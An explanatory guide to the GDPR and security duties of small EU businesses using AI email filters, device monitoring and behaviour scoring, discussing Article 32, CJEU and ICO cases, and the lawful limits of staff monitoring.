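# Data-protection and cyber security duties for small businesses that use AI security tools

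## Small firms, AI security tools and the law that applies to them

Small businesses hold personal information about their customers, staff and suppliers, and many protect it with software that uses machine learning or a language model to detect dangerous emails, programs and log-ins. In the European Union, the main law on such information is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The GDPR requires a firm to keep personal data secure, and a tool that stops intruders helps it do that. But the tool works by reading personal data, often a great deal of it, and the firm has to justify this as it would any other use of the data. Other EU laws are less central but can also apply, including the NIS2 directive on cyber security in listed sectors, the Cyber Resilience Act on digital products and the AI Act.

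### How small a small firm is

The *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (European Commission, 2003) sets the EU's size limits. A firm has to stay under the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to EUR 2 million | up to EUR 2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to EUR 10 million | up to EUR 10 million |
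| Medium-sized | fewer than 250 | up to EUR 50 million | up to EUR 43 million |

Together the three categories make up small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs. The Commission treats headcount as the main test. It lets a firm exceed one of the financial limits because wholesalers and shops naturally have high turnover for their size.

In the headcount, a person who works full-time for the whole year counts as one unit, and part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions. Owner-managers are included, but apprentices are not. A firm that belongs to a group must add in the group's figures, so a twelve-person subsidiary of a multinational is not an SME. A firm changes category only after it has been over or under a limit for two accounting periods in a row.

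SMEs are 99% of all businesses, according to the European Commission's *SME definition*. It also describes a "cliff-edge", a sharp rise in compliance obligations when a firm outgrows the SME category. In response, the Commission has added a small mid-cap category for firms just above the SME limits.

A hypothetical accountancy practice in an EU country has 12 full-time staff, 900 clients and a turnover of EUR 1.1 million, and is independent of any group. It buys AI email filtering and device monitoring from a managed security provider, an outside company that runs security tools for its clients and handles the alerts. Its staff also use a chatbot for drafting and for questions about tax. Its turnover would fit the micro category, but its headcount makes it a small enterprise. If five of the twelve went half-time, the headcount would fall to 9.5, and after two years at that level the practice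 would be a micro firm, even if its clients and files stayed the same.

Nobody at the practice works mainly in computing or law, which is probably typical of small firms. INE, Spain's statistics office, reports that 10% of firms with 10 to 49 staff employ a specialist in information and communication technology, compared with 36% of firms with 50 to 249 staff and 71% of larger ones. Only some of these specialists work in security, so at most 10% of the small Spanish firms employ a security specialist, and the real share is probably much lower. Other countries may do better than Spain, but small firms everywhere face similar financial limits. The practice takes in about EUR 92,000 per employee, so a thirteenth employee who brought in no fees would be a heavy cost.

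Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistics office, found that only 21% of SMEs trained their staff in ICT skills in 2024, compared with 73% of large businesses.

Euronews (2025), using Eurostat data for 2024, reported that 53% of small firms and 68% of large ones could not fill all their ICT posts. The lower figure for small firms may be misleading, because in earlier rounds of this survey Eurostat counted only firms that had tried to recruit, and most firms of a dozen people presumably never try. If the 2024 round worked the same way, a small firm that does try to recruit has roughly even odds of not finding everyone it wants.

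None of these surveys counts lawyers or privacy officers, but they are probably no more common than technicians in firms of this size. Most owners probably call an outside adviser when a question comes up.

Most EU firms have security measures, as the title of EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024) indicates, but a firm can have them without having a security specialist. About 65% of firms controlled access to their network, and the share with at least three measures ranged from 52% in Greece to 93% in Finland. The survey excluded firms with fewer than ten people, so it probably overstates security among small firms as a whole.

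EUbusiness, citing Eurostat data, reports that 26.8% of firms in professional, scientific and technical activities, the sector that includes accountancy, had an ICT-related security incident in 2023. That was the third-highest rate of any sector. Eurostat counts hardware and software failures as well as attacks, so the rate of actual break-ins was lower.

### What the tools do and which data they read

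An **email filter** checks messages before they reach the inbox. Older filters compare each message with lists of known bad senders, links and attachments. An AI filter adds a classifier, a model that its maker has trained on large numbers of good and bad messages. The classifier scores each new message, and if the score is above a set level, the filter holds the message back or attaches a warning. Many filters also keep a record of who normally writes to whom, and in what style. This record helps the filter detect a common fraud in which a criminal poses as a known supplier and asks for payment into a new bank account. Such a message may contain no link or attachment, so the filter can detect it only from the wording and the sender's habits.

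The filter has to process the whole message to catch that fraud. At the accountancy practice, this includes names, addresses, the text of the correspondence, and attachments such as tax returns, payslips and passport scans. Some of this falls into the GDPR's special categories of data, which get extra protection because misuse can do particular harm. A payslip, for instance, can reveal an illness or trade union membership.

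**Device monitoring**, which vendors sell as "endpoint detection and response", uses a small program on every laptop. The program records which other programs start, which files they open or change, which internet addresses they contact and who has logged in. It sends these records to the provider's servers, where a model compares the sequence of events with patterns typical of an attack. If a word processor opens a document, starts a command window and then begins to encrypt hundreds of files, that looks like ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. The tool can then cut the laptop off from the network within seconds.

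The records contain a lot of information about people, even though they look technical. They include user names, internet addresses and the times when each person was active. They also include file names, in which accountants tend to put the client's name. As a by-product, the practice acquires a fairly exact log of when each employee starts work, takes a break and stops.

Much of this fails against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because they need no malicious software. **Detection of unusual user behaviour** is meant for that case. The tool learns each account's usual hours, places, devices and number of files, then scores departures from that baseline. If an account that normally opens twenty client folders a day from one town downloads all 900 from another country at three in the morning, the score will be high. It may also be high for an employee catching up from a holiday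 flat before a filing deadline, so somebody has to check the alerts.

The tool uses log-in records, locations it infers from internet addresses, and the history of file use. From these it produces further personal data, in effect a running score of how unusually a particular employee is behaving. Vendors often include this function in an email or device package, so a small firm may have it switched on without having decided to.

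The newest of the common tools is the **language-model assistant for alerts**, which takes an alert and the log entries around it, explains them in ordinary language and suggests what to do next. This could be the most useful tool for a firm with no specialist, whose staff may not understand raw event codes. Its errors are also the hardest for such a firm to spot, because a fluent but mistaken explanation looks much like a correct one. The assistant reads all the data that comes with the alert, which may include the suspicious email itself, and the language model may run on the servers of a company other than the tool's supplier.

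The chatbot the practice's staff use raises some of the same issues, though it is not a security tool. An employee who pastes in a client's letter and asks for a summary has sent that client's data to the chatbot's supplier. The device monitor may well record that the employee visited the site, and the practice's owner may learn of the habit only from that record.

### The GDPR's basic terms

**Personal data** means any information relating to a living person who is identified or could be identified. The words "could be identified" matter most for security logs. A log entry may show only the account "u07" and an internet address, with no name. But the practice can quickly look up u07 in its list of accounts, so the entry is personal data when the practice holds it.

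The law is less clear for a company that holds the log without the list linking its entries to people. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) cites EDPS v SRB, a ruling of 4 September 2025 on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The EU's Court of Justice held that such data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". A supplier that receives only coded logs might benefit from this, but a small firm rarely will, because it nearly always has the list.

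The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a corporate client's annual accounts are mostly outside its scope, but the directors' names and the payroll are covered. With 900 clients, the practice may hold personal data about several thousand people, most of whom have never heard of the firm.

**Processing** covers almost anything a firm can do with data, including collecting, storing, consulting and deleting them, whether or not a person looks at them. A filter that scans a message is processing data even if it discards the result a second later.

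The **controller** decides why and how to process the data, and a **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf. The practice is the controller because it decided to filter its email and monitor its laptops. The managed security provider is a processor as long as it follows the practice's instructions. These roles do not depend on expertise, so the practice has the main responsibility for a system it could not itself explain, while the provider, which can explain it, has narrower duties. Many of the difficulties that small firms have with the GDPR start from this mismatch.

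Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that every controller must follow. The controller needs one of six lawful grounds for the processing. These include consent, a legal obligation and legitimate interests, which is available when the interests of the people affected do not outweigh the controller's need. The controller must treat those people fairly and tell them what it does with their data. It may collect data only for specified purposes and may not then use them for an incompatible purpose, so the practice cannot use its intrusion log to track staff hours. The controller must keep the data accurate and secure, and may hold only what the purpose requires, for only as long as it requires.

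Security tools are hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principles on how much personal data a firm keeps and for how long. A detection model generally works better with more data and a longer history. Intruders also sometimes stay in a network for months before anyone notices, and by then a log that the firm deleted after a week is no help. But each extra month of logs adds to the record of staff movements and to the data a thief could take. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so the firm has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it.

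A firm must be able to defend such choices under the principle of **accountability**, which requires a controller to comply with data-protection law and to be able to demonstrate that it does. For a firm of twelve, this means in practice recording why it bought the filter, what the filter reads, how long the logs are kept and who can see them. Without these records, the firm will find it hard to show that it complied, even if its decisions were sensible.

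The body most likely to ask is the **supervisory authority**, the independent national regulator for data protection. (Germany has a federal one and one for each state.) A supervisory authority can investigate complaints, demand documents, order a firm to stop a particular use of data, and impose fines. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and this limit is not reduced for small firms. Four per cent of the practice's turnover is EUR 44,000, so its theoretical maximum is EUR 20 million, about eighteen times its annual turnover. Fines must be proportionate, however, and an authority would be unlikely to impose anything near that sum.

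### Risk, not size, sets the level of duty

Many of the GDPR's duties grow with the risk to the people whose data is processed, and this is the main way the law fits those duties to different kinds of firm. A controller must choose safeguards that match how likely harm is and how bad it would be. If the risk is likely to be high, the controller has further duties, such as writing an impact assessment before the processing starts. The level of risk can vary within one firm. A thief who copied the practice's newsletter list could cause some unwanted email, while one who copied its payroll files and passport scans could impersonate people and borrow money in their names.

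The GDPR has no general exemption for small firms. Article 2, which sets its scope, excludes purely household activities and police work, among other things, but does not mention business size. A recital in the preamble encourages authorities to consider the needs of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, as defined in 2003, but does not release these firms from any duty. Only the Article 30 duty to keep a record of processing has a staff threshold, and the exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 staff has wide exceptions. The Commission's Omnibus IV package of May 2025 would replace those exceptions with a single test of high risk, as Pliauškaitė explained in *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

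There is a decent argument for ignoring a firm's size when setting its duties, because headcount is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A quarry with 200 workers may hold little data beyond its own payroll, while a firm of twelve accountants holds the financial records of thousands of people. The argument for considering size is cost. A retention policy takes about as long to write for twelve people as for 200, and the smaller firm has less income to pay for the hours. Scaling duties by risk accounts well for differences in potential harm but does much less to reduce the burden on small firms, because a firm must assess its risk before it can know how light its duties are, and it needs someone competent to do that.

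### The Digital Omnibus

Some of these rules may soon change. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the duties to report cyber incidents through a single regulation. A companion proposal on the AI Act became law in July 2026. Rijo traces the package to the competitiveness agenda that followed Mario Draghi's report of September 2024, and gives the Commission's estimate of the savings as up to EUR 5 billion by 2029. The governments of the member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they preferred national portals for incident reports to a single European one and rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not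 be personal for a body that cannot reasonably identify the person. Parliament must also adopt a position before negotiations between the institutions can begin. Two committees share the file there, and the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions for its *Ranking* (2026). The Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported on 7 December 2026, in *Digital Omnibus*, that Parliament's talks had paused after a split in the European People's Party, the largest group there. In the meantime, the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and its 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach still apply.

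## What counts as adequate security for a small firm

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to protect personal data with "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It does not specify that level, so a firm has to work it out from factors the article lists. A regulator or court may review the firm's assessment later, usually after something has gone wrong.

### The factors in Article 32

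The first factor is the likelihood and severity of harm to the people whose data the firm holds, such as identity theft, fraud or the exposure of a secret. The firm's own losses do not count. Article 32 covers accidents as well as attacks, so the assessment includes risks such as a laptop left on a train or a payslip sent to the wrong client.

The firm must also consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, which roughly means what kind of data it holds, how many people the data concerns, and why the firm holds it.

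Article 32 requires a firm to take into account the "state of the art", meaning the current level of protective technology. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, links the term to the most recent stage of technological development. The requirement is weaker than a duty to adopt the state of the art, so a firm does not have to buy each year's newest product. But the standard changes as technology develops, and security that was adequate in 2018 may be inadequate now.

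The last factor is the cost of implementation, which allows a firm to reject a measure that costs too much for the risk it would remove. Article 32 does not settle whether a poor firm may do less than a rich one that holds the same data. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, argued that courts should weigh the controller's "economic interests and technological capacity", according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*. The Court did not repeat those words in its judgment, but it told national courts to consider the circumstances of each case. A small firm can therefore argue that its means are relevant, but a court may disagree.

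Article 32 gives examples of security measures, which a firm needs only "as appropriate": encrypting data or replacing names with codes, keeping systems confidential and resilient, being able to restore data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the protection works.

ENISA writes that compliance with the GDPR cannot rest on "closed checklists", so a firm does not comply simply by having a fixed set of measures in place. Article 32 does not impose strict liability, so a careful firm can suffer a breach and still have complied. But a firm can infringe the article through carelessness before any data is stolen. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) concludes from recent British fines that a regulator can act on potential harm alone.

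### A breach does not prove bad security, but the firm has to prove good security

The leading case is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided in 2023. It was the Court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024).

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's systems and that personal data from them had appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about EUR 510, because she feared that somebody would misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and she had not proved any failure in the agency's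 security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

The CJEU held that a breach alone does not show that the controller's measures were inappropriate. It reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it, and that requiring controllers to demonstrate that their measures are appropriate would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

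The judgment then gives national courts a two-stage test. The court first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, considering how likely and severe they are. It then asks whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court has to examine what they were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. An invoice for an AI security tool would therefore be weak evidence of adequate security if the firm had installed the tool on only half its laptops, or if nobody read the alerts.

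The CJEU held that in a claim for compensation the controller must prove that its security was appropriate. The Sofia court had wrongly put that burden on the claimant. If claimants had to prove that security was inadequate, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. A taxpayer, for example, cannot find out how a tax agency configures its servers. An expert's report may help the controller, but a national court may neither require one in every case nor treat one as conclusive.

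A controller also cannot escape liability merely by blaming the criminals behind an attack. If it failed in its security duty, it must prove that the failure did not cause the damage. SCL summarises the Advocate General's view as liability for "presumed fault", which describes the result fairly well. The law presumes that the firm was at fault unless the firm proves otherwise.

The damage need not be financial. Fear that somebody will misuse the data can be enough, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the judgment. If 2,000 of the people whose data the accountancy practice holds each won EUR 510, the total would be EUR 1.02 million, nearly a year's turnover. A total that high is unlikely, since only a tiny share of the affected Bulgarians sued, but even a few dozen claims would be expensive for the practice to defend.

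### Why proof is hard for a firm that writes little down

A firm in this position has to prove what its security was like on the day of the attack, perhaps a year or more earlier. Settings change, and few small firms keep dated copies of them. Ransomware may have destroyed any records the firm had. The managed security provider may hold the only logs, and may delete them on its own schedule. The owner may remember asking somebody to set up backups but have no message or invoice to confirm it, because people in small firms settle a lot in conversation.

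The firm could pay a specialist to reconstruct the facts, but they cannot recover a log that no longer exists. The burden of showing adequate security should probably still fall on the firm, because it can record its own security far more easily than an outsider can discover it. A few dated pages a year would cover most of what a small firm needs to show, but a firm without a specialist may not learn which records it needs until a regulator asks for them.

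### Three British cases

The UK's version of the GDPR kept the EU's wording in *Article 32 Security of processing*. British decisions apply the same test but do not bind EU authorities. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has acted against several firms that appear to be fairly small, although its published accounts of the three cases below do not give staff numbers.

The best documented case concerns DPP Law, a Merseyside law firm that handles criminal and family cases and claims against the police. The ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025) reports that the regulator fined the firm in April 2025 over an attack in June 2022. *Access Controls & Breach Notification* (2025), an article from the privacy software company Syrenis, calls DPP "relatively small".

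The attackers got in through an administrator account on an old case management system. DPP had retired the system in 2019 but kept it running because it stored case files for six years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. DPP did not know the account's password and could not reset it. The account also lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. DPP did use MFA for remote connections to its network. It apparently noticed none of the roughly 400 attempts to force a way in from February 2022 onwards.

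DPP's firewall could not log data leaving the network, as Syrenis explains, so the firm saw no sign of theft. It learned of the theft when the National Crime Agency told it that 32 gigabytes of its files were on the dark web. The files concerned 791 people, including victims of crime and people under investigation but not yet charged. DPP also reported the breach late, which increased the fine. It said it would appeal, according to Trethowans' *ICO fines DPP Law £60K in rare GDPR action after cyber attack*.

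An AI tool that watches log-ins could well have detected 400 attempts on a disused account. But closing the account would have blocked that route at almost no cost, and MFA might have done the same. DPP's main failure was not keeping track of its accounts.

Levales Solicitors, another criminal law firm, had a similar weakness. An intruder used valid log-in details for an administrator account that lacked MFA and later published data on 8,234 people, 863 of whom the ICO considered at high risk. Levales had outsourced its IT and did not know what detection or monitoring it had. Since signing the IT contract in 2012, it had not reviewed whether the contract's security measures suited its data. The ICO set out these failures in its *Data Protection Act 2018 and UK General Data Protection Regulation Reprimand*. It imposed no fine and credited the firm with adding MFA and updating its contracts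 afterwards.

The third case involved paper records. Doorstep Dispensaree supplied medicines to care homes, and another regulator found unlocked crates of its sensitive records on premises open to the public. The ICO fined the company £275,000 in December 2019 for poor security and for failing to give people required information, as JD Supra's *English Court reviews the ICO's first GDPR fine (again)* reports. A tribunal cut the fine to £92,000 because the crates held less personal information than the ICO had thought, according to the ICO's *Court of Appeal rejects appeal against UK Information Commissioner's monetary penalty notice* (2024). The company appealed twice more and lost. In Britain too, a firm challenging a fine has to prove its case, according to Hill Dickinson's *Guidance from the Court of Appeal on the first ever monetary penalty* (2025).

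Penalties are hard to predict from these cases. Both firms held records of serious crimes, and each left an administrator account without MFA. The breach at Levales affected ten times as many people as the one at DPP, yet DPP was fined £60,000 and Levales was not fined. DPP's late report and the length of its failures, which Alston & Bird puts at four years or more, may explain some of the difference, but Levales had used the same contract for even longer.

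A firm's size affects the fine for poor security more clearly than it affects the duty to keep data secure. In a 2026 case against a much larger company, the ICO started from 15% of the £17.5 million legal maximum to reflect the seriousness of the failure. It then reduced that figure for turnover, mitigating factors and settlement, which brought the fine to £963,900, according to Mondaq's *Fine of nearly £1m by ICO against South Staffordshire*. A small firm could expect a larger reduction for turnover, but it would still have to meet the same test under Article 32.

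### Whether the state of the art now includes AI tools

Attackers use AI too, and if their methods improve, security that was once appropriate may no longer be. In a December 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the British security provider fromIT, reports that an AI model had broken into the network on every run, and that the NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The provider sells security services and gains from such warnings, but the GDPR does require controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary.

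Official advice to small firms has stayed mostly basic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) includes a single page for small businesses. The Centre advises them to turn on automatic updates, shut down websites they no longer need, and review the companies that store their customer data. It also advises them to ask whoever looks after their website how quickly that person would notice an attack and whether they could restore the site from a recent backup. The page does not recommend any AI security tool. It also omits MFA, probably because it concentrates on flaws in software and websites, but a firm would still be unwise to go without it. The Centre expects more of larger firms. It gives medium-sized firms a programme of immediate, short-term and medium-term actions, and adds long-term actions for large organisations.

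In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers similarly blame most successful attacks on simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. The trade association techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* notes that the letter recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, still calls effective security controls the best line of defence, but says organisations should also be able to detect and contain an intruder.

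The strongest evidence for a higher standard comes from the ICO, the only one of these bodies that enforces data-protection law. In *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the ICO expects every organisation that holds personal data to have the five controls of the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme: firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access control and protection against malicious software. It warns that these foundations alone are "not enough" against AI-powered threats. It also asks for MFA on email, remote access and administrator accounts, and for "comprehensive security monitoring" of activity such as unusual log-ins and unexpected data transfers. It describes AI as a powerful tool for defence, to be used under human oversight, but does not require organisations to use it.

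A firm of twelve cannot do that monitoring by hand, because nobody has time to read log-in records every day and an attack that starts on Friday night could be over before Monday. In practice the firm needs software that picks out suspicious events, and much of the software that does this well uses machine learning. The firm could therefore have a duty to use an AI tool even if no rule mentions AI. Cost may not be much of a defence, since FromIT advertises device protection from £4 per device a month, or £576 a year for twelve laptops, although somebody still has to deal with the alerts.

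MFA may show how a useful measure becomes an expected one. In the Levales reprimand, the ICO called it a basic measure that it would expect of organisations processing personal data, "regardless of risk". That phrase is odd, because the law's security requirements depend on risk. The best justification is probably that MFA is now so cheap that hardly any firm could call it disproportionate. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO also expects firms to learn from its earlier penalties, so each published case makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

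AI detection has not reached that point. It costs more than MFA, produces false alarms and reads far more personal data. As of December 2026, a small firm with MFA, prompt updates, tested backups and some automatic monitoring could make a good case that it meets Article 32, whether or not its tools use AI. A firm that holds sensitive data and has no monitoring at all would have a much weaker case than it would have had two or three years ago.

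AI-enabled attacks may raise the standard for basic measures sooner than they make new tools compulsory. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* urges organisations to install updates faster because attackers now find and exploit weaknesses more quickly. A firm that installs updates once a month is using the right measure but may be applying it too slowly.

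### The dispute over flexibility

Supporters of a flexible standard point out that it lets duties shrink when the risk is low. A joiner who keeps forty customers' addresses and phone numbers can comply with a locked phone, automatic updates and a backup. A single checklist for all firms would either waste the joiner's money or leave a criminal law firm's clients exposed. Checklists also go out of date. One from 2018 might have omitted multi-factor authentication.

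Any duty scaled by risk is open to the objection that a firm needs expertise to use the flexibility. Without it, the owner of a small firm knows only that security must be "appropriate" and that a court may examine the details later. Even specialists find it hard to put a figure on the risk to people's privacy, so the owner has no formula to follow. Some owners will buy more security than they need, to be safe. Others will do nothing because they cannot tell what would be enough. The different outcomes for Levales and DPP do not give either group much guidance.

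The ICO has in effect combined the two approaches by expecting a few named measures from nearly everyone and letting the rest depend on risk. This seems better for small firms than a purely flexible standard, because the owner at least knows where to start. But it is also more demanding, since the joiner now needs MFA as well, and a firm with sensitive data must still work out how far beyond the minimum to go. An approved certificate can help a firm show that it complies with Article 32, but is not enough on its own.

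### Applying the test to the accountancy practice

The practice would first assess the risks to the people in its files. A leak of payroll files and passport scans could seriously harm them, and an attack is fairly likely. *Cyber dangers of agents and vibe coding*, an article from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that half of the small businesses in a 2025 British government survey had experienced a breach or an attack. It adds that small firms attract criminals because they often hold personal information and have links to larger organisations. The survey figure includes failed attacks, so the chance of a serious loss in any one year is much lower.

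The second stage is to match security measures to those risks. The table lists a reasonable minimum for this practice, with the evidence that would help it show later that its security was adequate.

| Risk to clients and staff | Measures | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a stolen password | MFA on every account, including the provider's; closing unused accounts; alerts for unusual log-ins | A dated list of accounts, with the owner and MFA status of each |
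| Ransomware copies or locks client files | Automatic updates; device monitoring; a backup that an intruder on the network cannot reach | Update reports; the date and result of the last test restore |
| A false email diverts a payment or obtains a payslip | Email filter; a call to a known number before anyone changes bank details | Filter settings; the written rule; dates of staff training |
| Somebody loses a laptop | Encryption of the whole disk | A report showing that encryption is on |

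The practice has the AI email filter and device monitoring, so its technology is probably above the minimum. Its weak points are more likely to be the same as those at DPP and Levales. For example, it might still run an old tax program because it has to keep past returns, with an administrator account that a former supplier set up. The practice should ask its provider for a list of every account, close those that nobody needs, and put MFA on the rest. It should also find out who reads alerts overnight and what that person is allowed to do about them.

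The practice would not automatically infringe Article 32 by dropping the AI filter to save money. An ordinary filter, MFA and a firm rule about phone calls might control the risk of payment fraud nearly as well. Dropping the device monitoring would be harder to defend, because the practice would then have little chance of noticing a thief copying client files. In either case, the owner should write a note at the time, of about half a page, recording the reason, the date, the price and the alternative chosen.

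## When AI security tools monitor staff and customers

Device monitoring helps the accountancy practice show that its security is adequate, but it also records when each of the twelve employees starts and stops work. The practice has to justify collecting that record, even though it does so for security.

### The legitimate-interests test

Most firms that monitor for security rely on legitimate interests, the ground in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. A firm that relied instead on legal obligation would have to argue that its general duty to keep data secure, under Article 32, covers the particular tool it uses. Article 32 does not mention reading email or logging which files people open, and a law that serves as a ground for processing should be clear enough for people to foresee its effects.

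In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), the CJEU set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. A taxi passenger had opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the trolleybus company wanted the police to identify the passenger so it could sue. The Court asked whether the company had a legitimate interest, whether it needed the data for that interest, and whether the passenger's rights outweighed it. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, but the test is the same today.

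Security easily meets the purpose condition. Recital 49, part of the GDPR's preamble, describes network and information security as a legitimate interest and gives examples such as preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code. The organisations it lists include public authorities, emergency response teams and providers of security technology, but not ordinary firms such as accountants. This probably matters little, since the CJEU accepted in *Breyer* (2016) that a website operator could have a similar interest. However, a recital guides interpretation and does not itself permit anything. In its explanatory note on a draft compromise, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU observes that the GDPR mentions network security as a legitimate interest only in its recitals.

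Necessity is harder to show. Recital 49 covers only processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate", so the firm has to ask whether something less intrusive would work about as well. The practice's email filter has to read whole messages to catch a criminal posing as a supplier, but the owner does not need access to everything it reads. Device monitoring has to track which programs start and which files they change, but it can do so without taking screenshots or recording every keystroke. The practice also has to consider whether multi-factor authentication, which collects almost nothing about how people behave, could replace the tool that scores unusual behaviour. The scoring may still be necessary, because some intruders get past multi-factor authentication and some thefts are by employees, but the practice should be able to explain what the tool adds.

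The last step is to balance the firm's interest against the interests of the people affected. The balance depends on what they would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the monitoring could affect them, and which safeguards the firm has adopted. Clients and staff generally expect a firm to filter its email, and they benefit when it does, so the filter should pass this test. Scoring each employee's behaviour is more intrusive and can wrongly cast suspicion on someone, but it might still pass if the firm keeps the scores only briefly and lets very few people see them.

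Anyone whose data a firm processes on this legal basis can object for reasons specific to their situation. The firm must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. For example, an employee with regular hospital appointments might object to a tool that logs their location. The practice would still need to protect the employee's laptop, but it could probably record only the country they are in.

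Legitimate interests is not enough on its own when the filter reads special categories of data. The practice also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, and none of them mentions network security. It usually has an exception for holding payslips, because employment law requires it to process them, and it can argue that scanning them for malicious software is part of keeping them safe. That argument is sensible, but it is weaker for an unexpected email in which a client mentions an illness.

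### Why employee consent is usually a weak ground

A contract clause saying that staff agree to monitoring may not count as valid consent under the GDPR, because people must give consent freely and few employees can comfortably refuse their employer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, calls employee consent problematic for this reason in its 2020 guidelines on consent.

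Consent is also impractical, because people can withdraw it at any time. If one of the practice's twelve employees withdrew it, the practice would have to remove the monitoring from that employee's laptop, which would then be an easy way in for an intruder. And an employee cannot consent on behalf of the clients and suppliers whose messages the filter reads.

Consent can work when an employee can refuse without being worse off. For example, the practice might invite staff to install its security app on their own phones and offer a work phone to anyone who declines.

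### What staff must know, and how far monitoring may go

In 2007 a Romanian company asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to answer customers through a Yahoo Messenger account. It recorded his messages for about a week, then accused him of using the account for private purposes. When he denied this, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of company equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

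The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, decided in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. The vote was 11 to 6. A ban on personal use was not enough, because the national courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. The Court told national courts to consider:

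- whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring and its nature beforehand
- how far the monitoring went, and whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow
- what reasons the employer had, and whether a less intrusive method was available
- what the monitoring led to for the employee, and what safeguards applied

An email filter scans the content of messages, which the Court treats as more intrusive than recording who writes to whom. But software that scans a message for a second and discards the result is much less intrusive than a manager reading a transcript. The risk for a small firm is that the same product often lets an administrator open any message, and in a firm of twelve people the administrator may be the owner.

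The GDPR requires the firm to tell staff why it monitors them and on what lawful basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps the data, and what rights staff have. The practice could fit this on one page, which should mention the managed security provider and state that the device monitoring records log-in times. The practice can use a shorter passage in its website privacy notice to tell clients and other correspondents that it scans incoming email.

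National employment law can add to these duties, as Article 88 of the GDPR allows. In Germany, staff at a firm with five or more employees may elect a works council. If they do, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour. A German firm the size of the practice could therefore need that agreement to monitor devices.

In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined a small property company EUR 40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff, and published the decision without naming the company. Software on some employees' computers counted a person as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, and the company could deduct unexplained inactive time from their pay. The software also took regular screenshots. Cameras continuously recorded images and sound of the staff, including during breaks.

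The CNIL found that the software could not measure working time reliably, because someone on the phone or in a meeting is working without touching the keyboard. The screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. The company had told staff about the software only orally and had not carried out an impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator account for the monitoring data, which also breached the company's duty of security. A fine of EUR 40,000 would be 3.6% of the accountancy practice's annual turnover.

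### Security monitoring and productivity monitoring

An AI security tool may collect much of the same data as the French company's software. The main difference is what the firm uses the data for. The practice may use a log to check whether a 3 a.m. log-in was really its employee, but not to find out which staff leave early.

In a small firm, the person who handles security often also sets pay, so the temptation to use monitoring data to judge staff is strong. A written promise not to look helps, but technical limits are better. The firm can ask its provider to keep the raw logs and pass on only alerts, to hide employees' names until somebody has to investigate, and to switch off any report on working hours. It can also log everyone who opens the monitoring data, including the owner.

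A genuine investigation sometimes uncovers misconduct unrelated to security. Whether the employer may act on it depends partly on national employment law and is less certain than the ban on searching for such misconduct.

### When a firm needs an impact assessment

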